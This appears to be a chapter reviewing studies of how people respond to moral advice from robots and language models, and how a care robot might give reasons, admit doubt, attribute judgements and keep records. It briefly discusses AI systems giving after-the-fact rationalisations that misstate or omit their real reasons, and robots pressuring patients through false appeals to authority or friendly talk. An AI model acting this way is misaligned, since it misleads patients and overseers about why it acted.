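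Statements about simply following the assistant never made up more than 8 percent of the cadets' written explanations. Several cadets who had worked with the robot questioned whether it could judge moral matters, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Human assistants also drew criticism, and one cadet called his an idiot. As a group, the cadets with the robot still changed their answers as often as those with a human assistant.

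One limit of the study is that the cadets read the advice instead of hearing it, so the robot's voice and face played no direct part in persuading them. Another is that everyone got the two pieces of advice in the same order. Most cadets had leaned towards protecting civilians at first, and they may have returned to that view because the second piece of advice matched it or because they read that advice last. Giving half of them the advice in reverse order would have helped to show which explanation was right.

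The human group was also small. With 21 people in one group and 41 in the other, the true rates at which people changed their minds could differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction. Every group received advice, so some of the 30 might have changed their answers just because somebody asked them again. No group got advice from a robot they had just met, so we can't tell from this study what effect the three months had.

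### Language models that give advice on a screen

The cadet study doesn't explain why people changed their minds. Landes and colleagues investigated this in three studies of people in the UK, with advice shown as text on a screen and no robot. They asked whether people respond to an advisor's reasons or show moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because an advisor holds it, without weighing the reasons.

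In the first study, 189 people read six everyday dilemmas that set self-interest against consideration for others. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that it would sell for $300 online. Participants read four sentences of advice on each dilemma, then marked on a 100-point slider what the person should do. The advice favored the selfish option for some participants and the unselfish one for others. The language model GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half of the participants thought it came from a philosopher called Frederick Shields.

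Answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after unselfish advice. Whether people thought the advice came from ChatGPT or the philosopher made no clear difference, even though they rated the philosopher as more reliable. They also rated him as more trustworthy, but only when the advice was unselfish. Nobody answered without advice, so the 13-point difference doesn't measure how far either kind of advice moved people from the answers they would otherwise have given.

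The second study recorded 490 participants' answers before and after they received advice. Participants believed they were testing an experimental system called AdviceAI, but it was GPT-4o, instructed to give either useful or useless advice. When one participant asked about teammates who didn't do their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useful version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33.

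Participants then saw advice on a dilemma they had already answered. The advice appeared to come from AdviceAI, but the text was from the first study. Answers changed by 18.5 points on average, and people who had just read about interpretive dance changed theirs as much as the others did. That average counts changes in both directions, so it overstates how much the advice persuaded people. Among people who had used the useful version, selfish advice made answers about 18 points more selfish, and unselfish advice made them about 6 points more unselfish.

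In the third study, 663 people used only the useful version and got only selfish advice. One group got sensible reasons with the advice, such as the other things the extra $100 could pay for. Another group got no reasons, only a recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The last group got absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated at $200.

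Advice with good reasons was not reliably more persuasive than advice with none. Across those two groups, answers became about 8 points more selfish. Absurd reasons backfired, making answers about 7 points less selfish. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal, so they treat it cautiously. They also cite an independent study by Krügel and colleagues in which a short justification added nothing to the effect of ChatGPT's advice on a dilemma about sacrificing a life.

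### Is this moral deference?

Landes and colleagues think people defer to moral advice, though not blindly. An advisor's reputation made no difference, so people were apparently not following whichever advisor they trusted most. Good reasons made no difference either, so people did not seem to be persuaded by the argument. But absurd reasons made them less likely to follow the advice. The researchers conclude that people check each piece of advice for obvious faults and follow it if it seems good enough.

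Many philosophers think people should reach moral views through their own understanding. It would be odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend or a priest says so. Someone who adopts moral views this way may never learn to judge new cases, come to depend on the advisor, and end up living by values that are not really their own. Landes and colleagues consider deference to a language model particularly inappropriate because it has no commitment to truth.

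A patient deciding about her heart drug can sensibly take a doctor's word for how dangerous it is to miss a dose, but not for whether a longer life is worth the drug's side effects. That depends on what matters to her, and if she adopts the robot's answer, she may choose something she wouldn't have wanted after thinking it over.

Some defenders of artificial moral advisors care more about whether people act well than about how they reach their decisions. On their view, an exhausted nurse who follows sound advice has done nothing wrong. This is a reasonable defence of occasionally relying on sound advice. But people who only check that advice seems good enough will have trouble noticing when it isn't.

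The most likely explanation for the results, other than deference, is that participants supplied the reasons themselves. It is obvious why someone might prefer $300 to $200, and the version without reasons repeated both prices. A recommendation alone may have prompted people to reconsider a reason they already knew. In that case, they did weigh the reasons, and the advisor's list added nothing new.

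A recommendation may also make people feel permitted to do what they already want. Selfish advice had the larger effect in the second study, perhaps because some participants wanted to choose the selfish option and felt freer to do so once somebody had endorsed it. A robot's careless question may similarly make damage seem more acceptable. Other participants may have moved the slider a little out of politeness, since they thought they were helping to test a system. Good reasons may also have an effect too small to detect with 663 people.

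Researchers could test whether people defer to the robot or supply their own reasons for its advice by using dilemmas in which people don't already know the decisive reason. Suppose a patient wants to skip her drug on the day of her granddaughter's wedding because it makes her sleepy. Half of the participants would read only "She should take it", while the others would also read that missing a single dose could bring on a seizure at the wedding. If the second message persuaded no more people than the first, the case that people were deferring to the robot would be much stronger.

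### Which advisors people say they trust

Much of the distrust of artificial moral advisors concerns utilitarian advice, which recommends whatever has the best total result, even if this means harming someone. Deontological advice follows duties and prohibitions, such as the duty not to kill.

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK each read recommendations from human or AI advisors on two dilemmas. In some dilemmas, a person's death was the means of saving others, as when people hiding from soldiers must decide whether to smother a crying baby. In others, the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas away from several hospital patients and into a room with one person.

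Participants trusted the AI advisors less than the human ones, were less willing to rely on them in future, and blamed people more for following their advice. Even when participants agreed with an AI's advice, they were less likely to expect to agree with it again than when they agreed with a human's. They also distrusted utilitarian advisors, human or AI, in dilemmas where a death was the means of saving others. When Myers and Everett controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice, they found that participants trusted deontological advisors more in both kinds of dilemma.

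A robot that recommends hiding the patient's pill in her pudding, because she will be healthier and her family less worried, is giving utilitarian advice that relies on deception. If these results carry over, people would distrust the robot for this advice, and would distrust it more than a nurse who said the same thing. But the results may not carry over, because most decisions on a medication round don't put anyone's life at stake, and the participants never saw a robot.

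*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) extends the comparison to 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human advisors more than AI, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. They still tended to shift their own judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological.

This study, the cadet study and those by Landes and colleagues all found that people can be influenced by an advisor they say they don't trust. A hospital therefore can't assume that patients who distrust the robot won't be swayed by its bad advice. If 80 percent of patients said in a survey that they would never take moral advice from a machine, that would be poor evidence of how they would act after receiving it.

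### Can a robot talk people out of cheating?

All these participants were giving opinions about imaginary cases, which cost them nothing. Advice may have less effect when following it costs money. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Robot Moral Advice to Deter Cheating Behavior*, tested this with a die-rolling game in which online workers could cheat to increase their bonus. Before playing, they watched a video of either a small humanoid robot or a human, who gave no advice or one of three kinds:

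- **Rule-based advice** said that cheating to maximise the bonus was "morally wrong behavior".
- **Identity-based advice** said that it "will make you a cheater".
- **Role-based advice** appealed to what a good member of the online workers' community would do.

The role-based advice reduced cheating when a human gave it, but none of the robot's advice did. This may be because a human can plausibly belong to a community of workers and speak for its standards, while a robot can't. We would expect this difference if, as Sparrow argues, the force of a moral claim depends partly on the speaker's life. But the human's rule-based and identity-based advice didn't work either, and a single sentence in a video is a weak test of what a familiar robot could achieve in person.

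The experiments differ both in who gave the advice and in what they asked of people, so they don't show that text on a screen persuades people and robots do not. Giving up a bonus is harder than moving a slider. To separate the effect of the adviser from the effect of the task, researchers would have to show some players of the die-rolling game the same advice as plain text.

In an experiment where a robot encouraged university students to donate their lottery tickets, role-based advice brought in more donations than rule-based advice, according to *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice*. The closer participants felt to other students, the less they donated after the rule-based advice. Perhaps those who felt close to other students resented being told that they had a duty to help. The difference between the two kinds of advice doesn't establish that either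 worked better than no advice.

*Comparing Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms* (Wen, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared rule-based and role-based language. The results suggest that role-based language may work better when people also reflect on their role, and that practising afterwards may help them grow into it. Student nurses, for example, might think about what a good carer owes a reluctant patient, hear the robot's advice, and then talk to a patient who has refused a dose.

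A medication round depends on honesty, because a patient can hide a pill under her pillow and say she has swallowed it. There is little reason so far to expect that a robot would change this by telling her "It's wrong to lie about your medicine." Looking for the reason she hides the pill would probably help more, since a patient who does so because it makes her sick needs a different drug.

### Advice centred on the robot or on the person advised

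People sometimes expect different conduct from a robot than from a human, so a robot giving advice can recommend either what people would expect of a robot or what they would expect of the person it is advising. Suppose people expect a robot to report every dose a patient refuses, but expect a nurse to use discretion. If a nurse asks the robot whether to report a refused vitamin, robot-centred advice would be "yes" and person-centred advice would be "only if you're worried about the patient".

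*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* tested robot-centred and person-centred advice with a version of the runaway mine train story in which the repairman asks an assistant whether to divert the train, sacrificing one miner to save four. People tend to blame a human more for diverting the train, but sometimes blame a mechanical robot more for leaving it alone. The robot-centred advice was therefore to divert the train, and the person-centred advice was to leave it alone.

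The 555 participants read the illustrated story on a screen and judged the assistant without receiving any advice themselves. Almost 39 percent of those who read about a robot rejected the idea of blaming it. The researchers excluded them, along with people who objected to blaming anyone for advice, leaving 71 to 77 participants in each group. The table shows average blame and average capacity trust, which measures how capable and reliable the assistant seemed.

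| Assistant and advice | Blame (0 to 10) | Capacity trust (0 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human, divert the train | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Robot, divert the train | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Human, leave it alone | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Robot, leave it alone | 5.3 | 3.9 |

Participants blamed robots more than humans overall, and the difference was clearest when the advice was to leave the train alone. Robots got somewhat less blame for robot-centred advice than for person-centred advice, but the evidence for this was inconclusive. Robots and humans scored about the same overall on capacity trust. Humans averaged 4.5 and robots 3.7 on moral trust, which covers whether an advisor seems ethical and sincere.

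Participants trusted and liked both kinds of assistant more when they advised diverting the train. The simplest explanation is that participants thought saving four people was right, whoever suggested it. This also fits Myers and Everett's results, because the miner's death is a side effect of saving the others, and utilitarian advisors lost trust mainly when a death was the means of saving others. The experiment therefore gives designers no good reason to have a robot recommend what people expect of robots. A nurse who asks what she should do presumably wants advice about her own duties.

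### Who gets the blame

If the robot advises the nurse to accept a refusal and the patient ends up in hospital, people may blame the robot, the nurse or both. *The Power of Advice* (Hanson, Starr and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on how people divide blame in such cases. In the first, with 555 participants, people blamed advisors much as they would have if the advisors had made the decision themselves. This is probably the same experiment as the one in *I Need Your Advice*, since the papers share several authors and the number of participants is the same, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

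The second experiment had 1,326 participants and varied whether the advisor and the decider were each a robot or a human. It confirmed the result about advisors and showed that people penalise deciders for ignoring moral advice, most of all when a robot ignores a human's advice. If a nurse tells the care robot to leave a patient in peace and it keeps urging the patient to take the pill, people will probably have little sympathy for the robot.

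Hanson and colleagues' results suggest that people will blame the nurse if she ignores the robot's advice, but Myers and Everett found that people blame someone more for following an AI's advice than for following a human's. Both can be true, because she may get less blame for following the robot than for ignoring it, but more than if she had followed a human colleague.

All this evidence comes from people judging imaginary cases, and a hospital's own inquiry would look at the facts more closely. But a nurse who expects blame for overruling the robot has a reason to follow it that is unrelated to the patient. This pressure would be strongest if the robot logged its advice and the ward manager read the log after something went wrong. A hospital that wants nurses to use their own judgement should tell them beforehand that they may overrule the robot, and review the cases where they followed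 bad advice as carefully as those where they ignored good advice.

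## How a robot should give reasons, show doubt and say whose judgement it is

Suppose the patient refuses her heart drug and asks the robot not to tell anyone, but the robot pages the nurse. The patient is annoyed and wants to know why. The robot's designers have to decide what kind of reason it gives her, how much doubt it admits, what tone it uses and whose judgement it says the decision was.

### Explanations and justifications

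A robot explains a decision by saying what caused it, and justifies the decision by saying why it was right. Suppose a robot reports a person's refusal to take a drug, and the person asks the robot why it did that. The robot could explain itself by answering, "You refused a drug that's on my list." To justify itself, it could answer, "Missing this drug could put you in hospital, and I put that ahead of keeping your refusal private." In the second answer, the robot names the norm it followed and admits that it broke another one to do so.

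*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, on how justifications and explanations affect people's moral disapproval and trust after a robot has broken a norm. Justifications reduced disapproval and restored trust more than explanations did, even among people who disagreed with what the robot had done. The paper concludes that people blame the robot for the particular act but credit it with the ability to make trustworthy decisions in general.

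A care robot needs to keep the patient's trust even though she may go on thinking that it should have kept quiet, because it still has to bring her pills tomorrow. The result is compatible with the finding that reasons add little to the persuasive power of moral advice, since keeping someone's trust is different from changing her mind. *Justification optional* also reports that finding for advice from ChatGPT. But the participants were observers, while the robot gave away the patient's own secret, so her trust will probably be harder to regain.

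Timing may matter too. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes mixed results from earlier research on apologies, denials, promises and explanations. None fully restored trust, though the robot kept committing new violations and may not have given people enough time to recover. The paper's own robot therefore explains itself during the violation. The care robot could tell the patient just before it pages the nurse, or while it does so. If she finds out only when the nurse walks in, even a good justification will sound like an excuse.

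The reason must also be one a robot could plausibly have. In 2026, Vonasch, of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, tested this with an overly generous offer, a cookie that came with two dollars. When a robot justified the offer by saying that it had eaten cookies with friends, people found this implausible, imagined hidden risks and bad intentions, and accepted the offer less often. The experiment didn't involve a moral judgement, but people would probably react similarly to a care robot that said "I skipped mine once and regretted it".

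For the heart drug, the robot could say, "I'm telling the nurse now, because missing this one could put you in hospital. I know you wanted to keep it private."

### Is a reason composed afterwards honest?

A language model could write that line without any information about how another program decided to page the nurse. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, call such rationalisations highly problematic for social robots. They want a robot's explanations to be accurate about what caused an action, what purpose it served and which norms the robot took into account.

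A robot should give its reasons accurately because people plan around what it tells them. Suppose a patient refuses a medication, and the robot tells her it paged the nurse because missing the dose could endanger her heart. She will expect it not to report her for refusing a vitamin. If the robot actually paged the nurse because it is set to report every refusal, she will be wrong.

A robot can put its reason into words after a decision and still be honest. A judge may write out her reasons a week after deciding a case, and they are honest if they are why she decided as she did. Engineers can test a robot's stated reason by changing the fact it cites and running the decision again. If the robot says it paged the nurse because of the heart drug, they can rerun the decision with a vitamin in place of the drug. If the robot still pages the nurse, the stated reason probably made no difference.

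This test can mislead when either of two reasons would have been enough. If the patient was also confused, the program might page the nurse for that reason alone, so replacing the drug would not change the decision even though the danger was a real reason for it. The engineers would have to remove both facts and then restore them one at a time.

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, built a comparison with alternatives into the robot's answers. Their simulated robot goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can only afford one of them. It could walk out without paying, and it has a rule against that:

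⟨o⟩. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

G means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", so the robot must never leave the store while holding something it has not bought. The ⟨o⟩ makes the program count each object for which the robot breaks the rule. A second rule requires the robot to leave with as many of the objects as possible. The program can trade off rules of equal priority by their weights, but no gain under a lower-priority rule can make up for breaking a higher-priority one. The rule against stealing has higher priority, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch.

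When somebody asks why it did something, the program answers in one of these ways:

- If the question contains a mistake, it corrects the mistake. Asked why it bought nothing, the robot says that it bought the glasses.
- If nothing else was possible, it says so.
- If something else was possible, it works out an alternative course of action and compares the broken rules. Asked why it didn't leave with both objects, the robot says that this would have broken a more important rule, and it can name the rule and describe what it would have had to do.

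Sometimes the robot picks at random between two equally good options. When asked why it bought the glasses, it says it could have avoided buying them without breaking a more important rule. If asked for more detail, it explains that it would have bought the watch instead.

The care robot could use the same method to tell the patient, "I could have kept it private, but that would have broken a more important rule." Its reason would come from the comparison of rules that decided its action. The method has worked only in a simple simulated world, where every action has one certain result. On a ward, keeping quiet might or might not lead to harm, and Kasenberg and colleagues leave explaining such cases to later research.

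In a test of the answers, 89 people read five short transcripts in one of three versions. One version gave vague, human-written answers, such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules. Another gave the full reasons in clumsy phrases close to the logical formulas, and the third used the program's finished English. The finished version gave people the best understanding of what the robot meant and how it made decisions. People also trusted the robot more to follow norms in a principled way when they read the finished version than when they read the clumsy one (p = .004). Trust was also higher with the finished version than with the vague one, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = .060).

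The paper counts its hypothesis about trust as confirmed, which overstates the evidence. The evidence that good phrasing makes people trust a robot more is stronger than the evidence that giving its real reasons does. A hospital that wants a robot to give its real reasons should therefore require this of the manufacturer, since it can't count on patients to notice when the reasons aren't real.

If a language model words the robot's verdicts, it should also receive the condition that decided each one, so that a checker can block any other reason. Even then, a true reason may leave out something important. Arnold and colleagues accept that no explanation can list every cause. But suppose the manufacturer gave extra weight to swallowed pills because the hospital has a target for them. "Missing this could hurt you" would still be a sound justification, but it would leave out the target, which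 the patient might well have wanted to hear about.

### When a robot should admit doubt

Admitting doubt may count against a robot, even though it seems honest. Stellmach and Lindner, in *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, showed 80 German speakers a video of Immanuel, a 3D-printed robot head with a movable jaw and eyes. Immanuel described a runaway trolley that would kill five people unless a man on a footbridge pushed another man into its path. In one version, the robot said it would push him. In the other, it said "hm, I think, I would probably, hm, push the man", spoke more slowly, shook its head more and looked at the viewer less.

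The researchers expected the hesitant robot to get more blame. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both versions, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .052). They then excluded the 27 participants who had already heard of trolley problems, reasoning that they might have made up their minds without listening. Among the remaining 53, the median was 5 for the hesitant robot and 3.5 for the confident one (p = .029).

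This is weak evidence because the researchers narrowed the sample after the result for the full sample had missed the significance threshold, and they tested only for a difference in the direction they expected. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double the second p-value to .058, which also misses the threshold. Hesitation also made no clear difference to whether people thought pushing the man was wrong (77 percent for the hesitant robot, 73 percent for the confident one) or to how competent, warm or moral the robot seemed.

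If the effect is real, something other than candour could have caused it. Stellmach and Lindner suggest that the pauses made the robot seem to have thought about the act, and people blame deliberate harm more than impulsive harm. The robot may also have looked shifty. Or viewers may have objected to a robot that would kill a man despite being unsure about it. More than four in five participants said they wouldn't push him themselves, so they had good reason to think that a doubtful robot should leave him alone.

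That last possibility is the most useful one for designers, because it suggests that a robot's doubt should affect what it does as well as what it says. A care robot that is unsure whether the patient understands her refusal should choose an action that a person can still correct, such as calling the nurse. The patient has much less cause to blame a robot that admits doubt and calls the nurse than one that admits doubt but has already hidden the medicine in her food.

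The case for admitting doubt is strongest when reasonable people disagree about values, such as whether a longer life is worth a drug's side effects. A robot that sounds certain could accidentally settle such a question for the patient. If hesitant robots do attract more blame, hospitals also have a bad incentive to make every robot sound certain, since that is the easiest way to avoid complaints.

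But constant hedging would be useless. A patient who hears "perhaps" about every pill will stop noticing it, and then she'll miss the one time it matters. The robot should also say what it is unsure about, since she can often resolve a doubt about facts, while a doubt about values may be a reason to leave the decision to her:

- **The facts:** "I'm not sure whether you've had this one. Did you take a white pill at seven?"
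- **The values:** "This drug may give you more time, but it also makes you tired. People weigh that differently, and it's your decision."

A robot that uses the Andersons' method could use the calculation to decide how much doubt to express. Before speaking, it would change each score slightly and check whether the verdict stays the same. The refused vitamin would count as a close case, because with one more point of benefit the robot would call the nurse. But the verdict on a harmful refusal also flips if the harm scores move by one point, because the scale has so few steps. The robot would need a finer scale to tell real doubt from an effect of rounding.

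A better experiment would keep the robot's voice and gaze the same and change only the words. Stellmach and Lindner recommend a less one-sided dilemma and a version in which the robot decides to do nothing. Researchers could also compare a care robot whose doubt leads it to call for help with one whose doubt doesn't affect what it does.

### Matching the tone to the case

In *Not warm or cold, but appropriate* (Computers in Human Behavior, 2026), Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao tested whether the right tone for a chatbot depends on the stakes. They also found that a warm manner did not earn trust by itself. PsyPost reports that 447 people in China chatted with the program about personal stress for twenty turns, or about six minutes, before it answered a moral dilemma. The chatbot was warm with some people, expressing care and using emojis, and formal, logical and efficient with others.

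In the less serious cases, people tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotion. In the life-and-death cases, they credited the formal one with more moral agency and moral emotion, especially when it accepted harm to one person to save several. Zhang thinks people want a careful, reasoned answer when the stakes are high, with clear explanations and a sense of accountability.

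This is almost the opposite of the common-sense view that a concerned voice suits the heart drug better than the vitamin. The two may still be compatible. A chatbot that has been sending emojis seems ill-suited to advise on who should die, but a serious voice can express concern without being chatty. The participants were also judging a dilemma about other people, whereas the patient would hear about her own heart. They were mostly young and well educated, and they read text, so the study doesn't show how a robot should sound to an elderly patient.

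Arlinghaus, Straßmann and Dix (2024), in *A Robot’s Moral Advice Is Not Appreciated*, compared functional and social speech in a robot that gave 317 people recommendations on non-moral, somewhat moral or very moral decisions. The robot's speaking style made no difference to people's confidence in their decision, how helpful they found the recommendation or whether they let it affect their choice. All three depended strongly on how moral the decision was, and the researchers interpret this as greater resistance to a machine's advice on moral matters.

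The team's longer paper, *Increased morality through social communication or decision situation* (Arlinghaus, Straßmann and Dix, 2025), also has 317 participants, so the two probably report the same experiment. In the social style, the machine talked about itself, raised personal topics, referred to a continuing relationship and said "we". The researchers had hoped this would offset people's resistance to machine advice, but according to the longer paper's title, social communication worsened acceptance. Both papers can be right if acceptance worsened on measures other than the three in the shorter paper. Neither gives a designer reason to expect that friendly talk will make moral advice more welcome.

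At the bedside, social speech would sound like "We've done so well together this week, let's not spoil it now." This puts unfair pressure on the patient by suggesting that she would fail the robot if she refused. Plain speech works for both the vitamin and the heart drug, with a lighter tone for the vitamin. If she refuses the vitamin, the robot could say, "That's fine. I'll bring it again tomorrow." If she refuses the heart drug, it could put down whatever it is carrying and say, "This is the one for your heart. Missing it could put you in hospital." Neither line depends on the patient believing that the robot has feelings, so both avoid the objection that an emotional robot deceives her.

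### Whose judgement is it?

When the daughter asks the robot to hide the pill in her mother's pudding, it can object in its own name, the hospital's or its programmers'. Each wording implies that a different party is accountable if the objection is mistaken.

| The robot's words | Whose judgement it appears to be | When this is accurate | Whom the daughter can complain to |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is wrong." | The robot's own | The robot reached the verdict by its own reasoning | Nobody she knows of |
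| "The hospital's rule forbids this." | The hospital's | The rule exists and it decided the case | The ward manager |
| "I was programmed to object." | That of unnamed engineers | Somebody wrote this objection in advance | The manufacturer, if she can find the right person |

"This is wrong" is the clearest moral statement, and it may be true whoever says it. But it presents the robot as the judge, and a robot can't be held accountable. Some listeners will blame it anyway, others will ignore it because they don't accept that a machine can judge anything, and neither group will have a person to argue with.

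By citing the hospital's rule, a robot directs the patient to somebody who can defend the judgement or change it. But the claim would be false if a language model had come up with the objection and no such rule existed. A robot could also use the hospital's authority to intimidate. "The hospital's rule is that I report this" may be accurate, but "The hospital says you have to take it" is not, because a competent patient may refuse.

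"I was programmed to object" is accurate for a scripted line but misleading for a learned answer, because nobody decided on that particular objection. It also gives the daughter a reason to disregard the objection, since it suggests the robot would have objected whether or not there was a good reason. A nurse who follows a hospital policy doesn't usually introduce it by saying she was trained to mention it.

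Arnold and colleagues describe a case where attribution would have helped. A robot patrolled a boardwalk near Los Angeles and advised people not to litter. When a fight broke out, a distressed bystander pushed its buttons to call the police, but no call went through and the robot continued its patrol. They suggest that such a robot could explain its role and the rules it follows, and say that only an authorised city official can redirect it. The bystander would then have known to phone the police instead.

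The best wording for the care robot gives a reason and names someone the daughter can talk to: "I won't hide it, because she has refused it. That's the rule on this ward, and the ward manager can talk to you about it." If the robot worked out the verdict itself, it could say, "I worked this out from her doctor's instructions, and her doctor can change them." Both lines depend on the hospital having given somebody that responsibility, because otherwise the robot would be sending the daughter to an office where nobody can help her.

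### Records that others can check

The robot gives the daughter its own account, and after an accident someone will need to check it. In 2017 Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record what a robot's sensors detect and relevant data about its internal state, so investigators could find out what happened and why.

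Suppose the patient refuses her heart drug on Friday night and an ambulance takes her to hospital on Saturday. Her daughter says the robot told her mother it was fine to skip the dose. A useful record would contain what the microphone picked up, which drug was due, the scores or rules the program used, the verdict, the words the robot spoke and when it paged the nurse, if it did. Investigators could then tell whether the robot misheard the patient, someone had entered the wrong harm score, the language model left out a warning, or the robot did everything right and nobody answered the page.

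A record reveals less when the robot uses a language model, because investigators can see the model's input and output but not why it gave that answer. Running it again may produce a different answer. The hospital should at least record which version of the model it used. Records also create a privacy problem, because a patient's refusals and her remarks about her family are more intimate than a cockpit conversation. A hospital needs to decide in advance who may open the record and for what purpose, and how long to keep it.

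The engineering association IEEE has a voluntary standard on transparency, IEEE 7001-2021, developed by a working group that Winfield chaired. It describes testable levels of transparency separately for users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings. For users, a manual is enough at a low level. At a higher level, the user can ask the robot why it has just done something, and at a higher level still, what it would do in a given situation. The patient could then ask, "Who will you tell if I don't take this?" before deciding whether to refuse.

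The standard gives a hospital something definite to put in a contract. "The robot must answer questions about its last action" is much easier to test than "the robot must be transparent". But the standard doesn't specify which level the hospital should choose, and a transparent robot may still make bad decisions.

### What the law requires a robot to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a more basic duty. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. The Act set August 2026 as the duty's start date.

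The exception probably covers a metal robot with a tray of pills, but may not cover a humanlike voice from a bedside speaker. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, add that providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is meant for them. A patient with dementia may not recognise what is obvious to the daughter, so a provider of care robots would be unwise to rely on the exception.

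The duty may not apply to every care robot. The recitals exclude systems that only follow rules written entirely by people, so a simple scripted reminder could be exempt. A robot that recognises speech with software trained on data would probably count as an AI system. The duty is only to reveal a machine, so it doesn't require anyone to reveal a human operator controlling the robot from another room.

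Telling a patient "I'm an AI system" also leaves out most of what she needs to know about a moral judgement. Article 50 does not require the robot to tell her whether a person wrote its words in advance, how certain the judgement was, whose rule it applied or whom she can complain to. A hospital that wants her to have these details has to ask the manufacturer to include them, or have a nurse explain them on the day the robot arrives.
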